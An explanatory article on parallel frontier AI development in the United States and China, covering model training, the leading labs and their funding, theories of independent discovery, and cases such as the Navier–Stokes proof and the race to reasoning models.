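# Parallel development and competition in frontier AI research between the United States and China

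## Who builds frontier AI in the United States and China

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and the two countries' companies keep releasing similar systems within months of each other. This is parallel development, in which separate groups build similar systems at about the same time. The term applies whether the groups have no contact or one learns from the other's papers or trains on the other's model.

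### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that determine what the function computes. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

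Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, through the model and compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually came next. The error on one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. After each batch of text, the training software works out which small change to every weight would lower the average error, and makes that change. The model learns grammar and chemistry without anyone writing in the rules or facts, because training improves its predictions and predicting chemistry textbooks well requires encoding a good deal of chemistry.

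The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training turns it into something people can use. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a task instead of imitating examples, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from the judgments of people who compared answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produced reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer.

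In a post on 25 May 2026, reprinted in PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*, Elon Musk wrote that the main training run for one version of his Grok model had finished, including supplementary training on data from the coding tool Cursor. Fine-tuning was under way, reinforcement learning would begin within days, and Musk expected to release the model in two to three weeks.

Developers can also use computing power after training, while the model is answering. According to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026), Meta studies how its Muse Spark model improves through pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use. Longer reasoning takes more computing power for every question, so Meta's reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalizes thinking time.

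All of this consumes compute, meaning computing power, which engineers measure in operations or in chip-hours. A rule of thumb for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters at work on each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause would need ten years for that, and a thousand such chips would need less than four days. Frontier runs since then have used hundreds of times as much. *N* can be far smaller than the full parameter count, because many recent models use only some of their weights on any one token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and 42 billion active ones, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable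 US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so the smaller number governs what a training run on a given amount of text costs.

Compute is the main expense of a frontier developer. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. The commitment overstates the cost of training because it also covers the computers that answer customers' questions. OpenAI expects to spend roughly $122 billion on compute for research alone by 2028, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026).

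### Open weights and closed models

Once training ends, the weights are a file, and the developer decides who gets it. If the developer publishes the file, the model has open weights: anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Open weights do not amount to an open recipe. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and part of the method to themselves, so a rival can use the model without being able to repeat the training. (Companies and journalists often write "open source" where they mean open weights.)

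The difference between closed and open-weight models had practical consequences in June 2026. On 12 June Anthropic suspended its closed model Claude Fable 5 on the instructions of the US government, and it restored access on 1 July. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published its weights four days later. Claude Fable 5 had ranked first for programming on the comparison site Code Arena, and GLM-5.2 second. As Toyo Keizai's *｢中国版アンソロピック｣智譜AIの時価総額20兆円超えは妥当なのか* (2026) points out, a Chinese model was the best one available to programmers during those weeks. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

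American developers mostly keep their best models closed, while many of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), says one reason Chinese developers publish their models is that developers worldwide then help test and improve them. The division is not fixed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes. In October, Meta published weights again with Muse Spark Open.

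### The American developers

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Investors fund most of its work. By June 2026 it had raised more than $180 billion and was still spending more than it took in, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*. Microsoft has invested $13 billion since 2019, and Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026) lists SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia among the later backers. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, and had moved its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising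 Continues* (2026).

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, was the first to go public. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. A private sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet raised another $26 billion. The first day's trading valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Public shareholders have little say because the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

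Google and Meta pay for their models out of older businesses, chiefly advertising. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. Its capital spending in the third quarter exceeded the cash its whole business brought in, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Meta builds its models at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Alexandr Wang is Meta's AI chief.

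Musk founded xAI, the developer of Grok, in 2023. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Eleven of its 12 original co-founders had reportedly left by April, leaving only Musk, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. SpaceX has agreed to let Anthropic, a direct competitor, use the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built for itself and that holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

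### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the AI research unit of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up the company in 2023 and took no outside money until June 2026, when he raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) on unusual terms. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. Only China's state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. After a further round in November, the company was worth about $86 billion and Liang still owned 67.4% of it, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

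Moonshot AI and Z.ai are closer to the American start-up pattern. Yang Zhilin, a former professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who had also worked at Meta and Google, founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company makes the Kimi models, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that Moonshot was worth about $50 billion in October 2026 and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. It also cites a report that Chinese regulators had opened a data-security investigation of both Moonshot and DeepSeek.

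Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Tsinghua researchers founded it in 2019, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds back it, according to NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO*. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Alibaba and ByteDance, like Google and Meta, fund their AI work from established internet businesses. Alibaba, the online-shopping and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, left in March 2026. *周靖人走下主舞台* (正见TrueView, 2026) describes how Alibaba reorganised its AI work three times by June, ending with the model team in a division directly under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. In September, Alibaba made Dayiheng Liu, a senior researcher, head of the Qwen language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen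 LLM Team*.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was founded by Zhang Yiming and runs China's most popular chatbot, Doubao. Wu Yonghui, whom it hired from Google DeepMind in February 2025, leads its model team, Seed, which has about 2,000 people, according to Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026). Reports of its capital spending for 2026 range from about $29 billion to $70 billion. The higher figure, in US dollars, is the most the company was discussing in May, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), which adds that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $725 billion between them.

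### Many strong laboratories, few leaders

Frontier AI development is spread across more companies in China than in the United States, Mehran Gul argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). He writes that the contest at the very top is among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and MiniMax. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026, LongCat 2.0, which it had trained without any Nvidia chips. Gul concludes that China would still be at the frontier if one or two of its companies failed badly.

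He cites Meituan's place in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but customers there choose by price as well as quality, so a high rank is evidence that a model is good value, not that it matches the best. The turnover among the Chinese leaders is more convincing. In 2026, models from three different laboratories drew attention as challenges to the American companies: DeepSeek's V4 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. The American lead may also rest on slightly more than three companies, perhaps five, which is still a small number. By September, the models ranked above Kimi K3 included some from Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

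The laboratories are less separate than their number suggests, because some share investors and some are backed by competitors. Tencent has stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Alibaba backs two of its competitors. In the United States, Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Timeline

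*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) treats GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's o1 as the starting points of new phases in AI. The table lists these three with the first large Chinese language models and the main releases since. Dates are for the first announcement or release, which can come well before general access. For example, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders two weeks before it opened the model to developers and businesses (EconoTimes, *Pichai Expects Gemini 5.0 to Improve on Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

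| Date | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | United States |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | China |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | China |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | United States |
| September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | United States |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | China |
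| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | United States |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | China |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | United States |
| 13 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| 17 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | United States |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States |

Dates this close together raise three questions. Why do competing companies under two rival governments build such similar systems? What lengthens or shortens the lag between one country's first model at a given level of capability and the other country's first model at that level? If neither country stays ahead for long, does it make sense for them to race, and could they agree on limits that both would keep?

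## What counts as independent discovery

Release dates alone do not show whether the makers of two similar models worked independently. Sociologists of science, who studied this problem long before AI, use the term "multiple discovery" when two or more groups reach the same result and each would have reached it without the others.

### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that had been made independently by different people. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* repeats some well-known pairs: Newton and Leibniz for calculus, Darwin and Wallace for natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who applied almost simultaneously for patents on the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention depends mostly on what people already know, rather than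 on exceptional individuals, and so rejected the view that without Newton there would have been no calculus. Once there were boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to put a steam engine in a boat.

Ogburn did not think this settled every case. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, and he could not say what other societies had lacked. Some of the list's entries are also loosely matched, such as Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity and that of three botanists who arrived at the same laws in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than the other's, and that rivals disputed whether some of the work was independent.

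The sociologist Robert K. Merton took the argument further in 1961. He argued that multiples are the normal pattern, and that many singletons, discoveries made by only one person or team, look unique only because other researchers dropped their own work when they saw the result in print. Merton still recognized individual genius. He credited the physicist Lord Kelvin with 32 multiples, and it took some 30 other scientists to duplicate what Kelvin did alone.

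Separate groups may find the same thing at the same time because they share prior knowledge, since they read the same papers and use the same tools. They may also share a need, though Ogburn called necessity only half the explanation. Parents have always wanted to keep their babies alive, but for most of history that wish produced no effective medicine. The timing may also be chance, since when many people try many things, some of their successes will coincide.

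### The chance model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price put the chance explanation into numbers in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples end up with no hand on them, some with one and some with several. Each apple stands for a possible discovery, and each hand on it stands for a group that makes that discovery.

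Suppose *n* groups work in a field and each has a small chance *p* of finding a particular result, whatever the others do. The average number of finders is *m* = *np*. If *n* is large and *p* is small, the number of finders follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* finders is

P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / *k*!

Nobody finds the result with probability e⁻ᵐ, and exactly one group finds it with probability m e⁻ᵐ. Historians can only see results that somebody found, which is a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵐ of the total. Among those, the share with two or more finders is

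(1 − e⁻ᵐ − m e⁻ᵐ) / (1 − e⁻ᵐ)

| Average number of finders, *m* | Results that nobody finds | Share of found results with two or more finders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

Price compares discoveries to apples and assumes that an average of one hand reaches for each. For every 1,000 results, the Poisson formula then gives 184 with two finders, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's collection of multiples contained 179, 51 and 17. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Simonton summarises two further tests of the model. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's collection and that of Ogburn and Thomas. A year later he examined 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found most support for chance as the explanation, followed by the state of knowledge and interests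 at the time.

If chance matters this much, several people finding a result independently does not mean its discovery was inevitable. When available results have one finder each on average, more than a third go unfound, and Simonton concluded that scientific progress is largely indeterminate. In a 2004 book he combined the explanations, treating chance as the primary cause and logic, genius and the spirit of the time as factors that help or constrain it.

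The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Simonton later ran simulations under several assumptions, some of which let researchers hear of each other's successes and failures. All of them gave the same spread of doubles and triples, and they differed only in how many results nobody finds, which no historian can count. The fit also breaks down for discoveries with the most finders. In Price's version, fewer than one result in 1,000 has six or more finders, but Merton had at least eight such results.

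The likely reason is that the model gives every result the same average number of finders, although some attract far more effort than others. Multiples are rare across science as a whole. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes estimates of 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and about 8% for the chance that someone reinvents a given invention within a decade. Lawsuits over competing patents suggest 0.02% a year, about one-fortieth of the yearly reinvention rate. A share of 2–3% corresponds to an *m* of about 0.05. These averages include many results that hardly anyone else was looking for, so they are a poor guide to frontier AI, where a dozen well-funded companies are pursuing the same results.

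Frontier AI also breaks the Poisson formula's assumption of many groups with small chances of success, but this matters less than breaking the assumption that groups do not communicate. If eight groups each have a 30% chance, the exact share of discoveries made by two or more groups is 79%, and the formula gives 76%. News of a success, however, can make other groups give up, which reduces the number of multiples, or start work, which adds cases that look like multiples but are not.

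Extending the model slightly gives the expected time between discoveries. Suppose five groups work separately, each with a constant monthly chance of success, and each would take two years on average to succeed alone. On average, the first group succeeds after about five months and the second about six months later. Independent work would therefore produce a gap of a few months between similar systems if several groups were close to the same result, so such a gap is not evidence of copying. It also does not show that the groups were independent.

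### A scale of dependence

To judge independence, one has to look at what the later group had from the earlier one.

| Level | What the second group has from the first |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | Nothing, not even the news that the first group succeeded |
| Aided by an existence proof | The knowledge that the thing can be done |
| Built on published methods | Papers, reports or talks that explain how |
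| Built on released weights | The finished model, which its developer has made public |
| Trained on a rival's outputs | Answers collected from the rival's model |
| Stolen | Secret designs, code or weights |

An existence proof is the knowledge, gained from a rival's success, that something can be done, but not how to do it. It can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would earn $400 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance should expect to lose $60 million and will not start. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 60%, the company should expect to gain $140 million. The knowledge also helps after the project starts, because engineers whose first attempt fails will look for their mistake instead of abandoning the approach. OpenAI's o1 gave other laboratories an existence proof for reasoning models.

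The levels are ordered only roughly by how much help the second group gets. Released weights rank below outputs, even though weights are a complete model and outputs are only samples of what a model does, because the owner has offered the weights to everybody. Training on outputs is called distillation. A group can be at several levels at once, for example if it uses published methods for one part of a system and stolen code for another.

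The scale records what a group received, not how much the group needed it. Need can be judged by a counterfactual test: would the second group have succeeded without the first, and when? If it would have succeeded two months later anyway, the help saved it two months. Nobody can observe that later date, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence. The case that the second group would have succeeded anyway is stronger if it used a different method, if third parties were close to the same result, or if experts had predicted the result before either group announced anything.

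Dated work from before the news is even stronger evidence of independence. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had by then spent months showing other mathematicians his own 900-page draft proof, which he wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, but if it is correct, Masullo did not need Alpöge's announcement to find a proof.

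### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. He had taken a hint from a wartime American report on scrambling telephone speech. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method based on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, based on a different problem in number theory. GCHQ kept all of it secret until 1997.

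Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, together with essentially the same method as Williamson's. A year later, three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks's. The Americans did not know that anyone had done this before, because GCHQ had announced nothing, and they found the two methods in the opposite order. GCHQ was worried about the cost of delivering keys to military units, while Diffie and Hellman were thinking of strangers doing business over computer networks. Few cases in the history of technology are as clearly independent. The overlap is not complete, since Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which GCHQ had not thought of.

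### The two Soviet bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose details Soviet designers had from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project and spied for Moscow, so this case belongs at the bottom of the table. The Soviet project also had the kinds of help listed at the other levels. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work, and Stalin put the project under a special committee two weeks later. The US government also published a general account of its methods in August 1945.

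The theft counts for much less on the counterfactual test. Soviet physicists had published calculations on nuclear chain reactions before Germany invaded in 1941. In 1942 one of them, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The historian David Holloway has estimated that without the spies the Soviet Union would have had its bomb in 1951 or 1952. In 1951 it tested its own design, which was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful. For much of the time the Soviet program was held back by a shortage of uranium, which Fuchs could not supply.

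The hydrogen bomb is harder to classify. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for one, but they did not work, and the Americans dropped them. The design that did work uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. The Americans tested it in November 1952 and the Soviets in November 1955, after Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues had built a different and more limited weapon. The Soviets certainly knew from the American test that such a bomb was possible. Some American researchers later argued that the Soviets also worked out the design from fallout, but Soviet participants denied it, saying that they had collected no useful samples. If they are right, the Soviets took about three years to match the Americans with little help, after taking four years to copy the atomic bomb from stolen plans. The length of the delay depended less on the amount of help than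 on reactors, factories and trained people, which the Soviets had lacked in 1945 but had by the 1950s.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its system of AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year with Alpöge on closely related questions. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

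Buckmaster and Alpöge started from published methods. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had shown how to construct blow-ups with the help of an outside force. Most experts leave this force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference, according to Scientific American. Tao (2026) describes the technique in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. One takes a known solution and adds a small, rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more violent but barely changes the force, then repeats this without end. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so they may have had access to the Madrid papers, but the company writes that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

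OpenAI also had some reason to think the problem could be solved. It writes that on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions worth $1 million each, had been solved, and that it began its own attempt in response. "We were curious if ours could do it too", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* likewise reports that vague rumours prompted the effort. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI's attempt went on to solve. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but had not yet solved the harder problem.

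Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI. Almost nobody else used an outside force, so when he heard that OpenAI's proof had one, he called it a "bright red flag". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, and the two that ask for a blow-up allow a smooth force. Agents with one of those versions had good reason to use it. OpenAI's agents had also found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have at the time.

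The remaining question is whether the pair's drafts influenced OpenAI's model, and only OpenAI has the records that could settle it. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The Indian Express points out in *Navier-Stokes problem* that de-identification removes a person's identity but may leave their ideas in. It adds that another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had asked OpenAI a similar question about his own private conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, which would cover the pair's breakthrough of 15 August but not their earlier drafts. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that there is no proof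 that the pair's private work trained the model.

The counterfactual test gives a clearer result here than the scale does. Mathematicians had expected the problem to be solved soon. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao thought Buckmaster and Alpöge's work made a solution look very feasible in the near future. In the same week, a separate team released a promising candidate for an Euler blow-up, found with a neural network, which Tao (2026) called "completely independent". OpenAI had a much stronger model in training from 28 August and would probably have tried it on famous problems eventually. The rumour probably saved it weeks or months.

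Buckmaster and Alpöge were the second group to publish a proof for Navier–Stokes, on 20 November, when OpenAI's was already public. Their proof needs no outside force, so it is a stronger result than OpenAI's. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it follows one of the routes experts had expected to work, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies close by.

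### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) describes the discoveries as independent, but outsiders cannot check this because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* mentions weeks of speculation before the announcement. A rumour about one company may have prompted the other to look, as happened with Navier–Stokes, or the rumour may have started after both had finished. The companies also did not name the algorithms. If they found different weaknesses, this is parallel development of an ability rather than a multiple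 discovery.

The companies nevertheless concluded from it that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that American laboratories are not the only ones. The chance model supports this if the two discoveries were independent. If each of five other laboratories had an even chance of finding such a weakness within a year, the probability that all five would fail is 1 in 32. But if one company searched only because it had heard about the other, there was only one unprompted discovery, and an even chance for each of the other laboratories looks too high.

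According to AFP, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend the research. Even if they do, laboratories in China and elsewhere now know from the companies' announcement that an AI model can help find such weaknesses, though not in which algorithms or by what method.

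## How OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of parallel development in the two countries. DeepSeek and Moonshot both published their training methods, and DeepSeek also described approaches that had failed. OpenAI released the first of these models but disclosed far less about its methods.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. It also announced scores for the finished o1, which it released in December. The most quoted score came from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12%.

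OpenAI described its method only in general terms. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use its chain of thought well, and that accuracy rose steadily with more compute, both in training and when answering. It did not name the algorithm, explain how it scored answers or describe the training problems. Users saw a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons for hiding the full version.

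Three Chinese laboratories showed reasoning models within eleven weeks of o1-preview's release. Moonshot announced k0-math, which handled only mathematics, on 16 November. DeepSeek followed on 20 November with R1-Lite-Preview, and Alibaba with QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed* reports that DeepSeek's preview scored 52.5% on the AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, and that users could read its reasoning in full. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) thought this comparison flattered DeepSeek, since o1-preview was already 74 days old and much weaker than the full o1. The commenter also said that outsiders could not tell whether the two companies used the same algorithm.

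DeepSeek answered much of this on 20 January 2025, when it released R1 (Live Science, *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*, 2025). It published the model's weights and a detailed report on its training. Within hours Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, also with a technical report, but did not release the weights. OpenAI reported the first two scores in the table, and Moonshot reported the last. The rest, except R1-Lite-Preview's, come from DeepSeek's report, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

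| Date | Model | Developer | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6% |
| 12 September 2024 (score only) | o1 | OpenAI | 74.4% |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 52.5% |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0% |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, updated version | OpenAI | 79.2% |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8% |
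| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 77.5% |

The 2024 exam had 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 points, and the three highest scores are within one problem of each other.

### The shared recipe

DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at the same basic method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many complete attempts at each problem, and an attempt earns a reward if its final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Attempts in which the model checks its work, notices a mistake and starts again reach a correct answer more often, so training makes these longer attempts more common.

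To turn the rewards into changes of the weights, DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the model makes *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two right attempts strongly and lowers that of the six wrong ones a little. If seven of the eight had been right, each of those would get only +0.38, and the single wrong attempt would get −2.65. An attempt therefore counts for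 more when it is unusual for the model at its present level.

The training software turns the advantages into a change of weights by increasing the average, over all attempts, of

min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*ᵢ) − *β* × KL

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping limits how much the software can gain by changing that probability in one go. With *ε* = 0.2, a common setting, raising a correct attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. DeepSeek set *ε* to 10 in one stage of R1's training, which almost removes the limit. KL measures how far the new model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek multiplied it by only *β* = 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

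GRPO needs only the scores of the group, so it does without the second network that the older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses to predict from an unfinished answer how well it will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model itself and takes a lot of memory. Guo and colleagues add that the prediction becomes less feasible for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

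If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That is 93% for *p* = 15.6%, the AIME score of DeepSeek's model before this training, but 15% for *p* = 1% and under 2% for *p* = 0.1%. The procedure therefore works only on a model that already gets some answers right. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* that the base model has to be a decent guesser, with the correct answer somewhere among its more probable ones.

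DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Scores improved only when the team moved to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero to show how far reinforcement learning alone could go. It started from V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. The team skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers because it thought human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. It instructed the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following the format.

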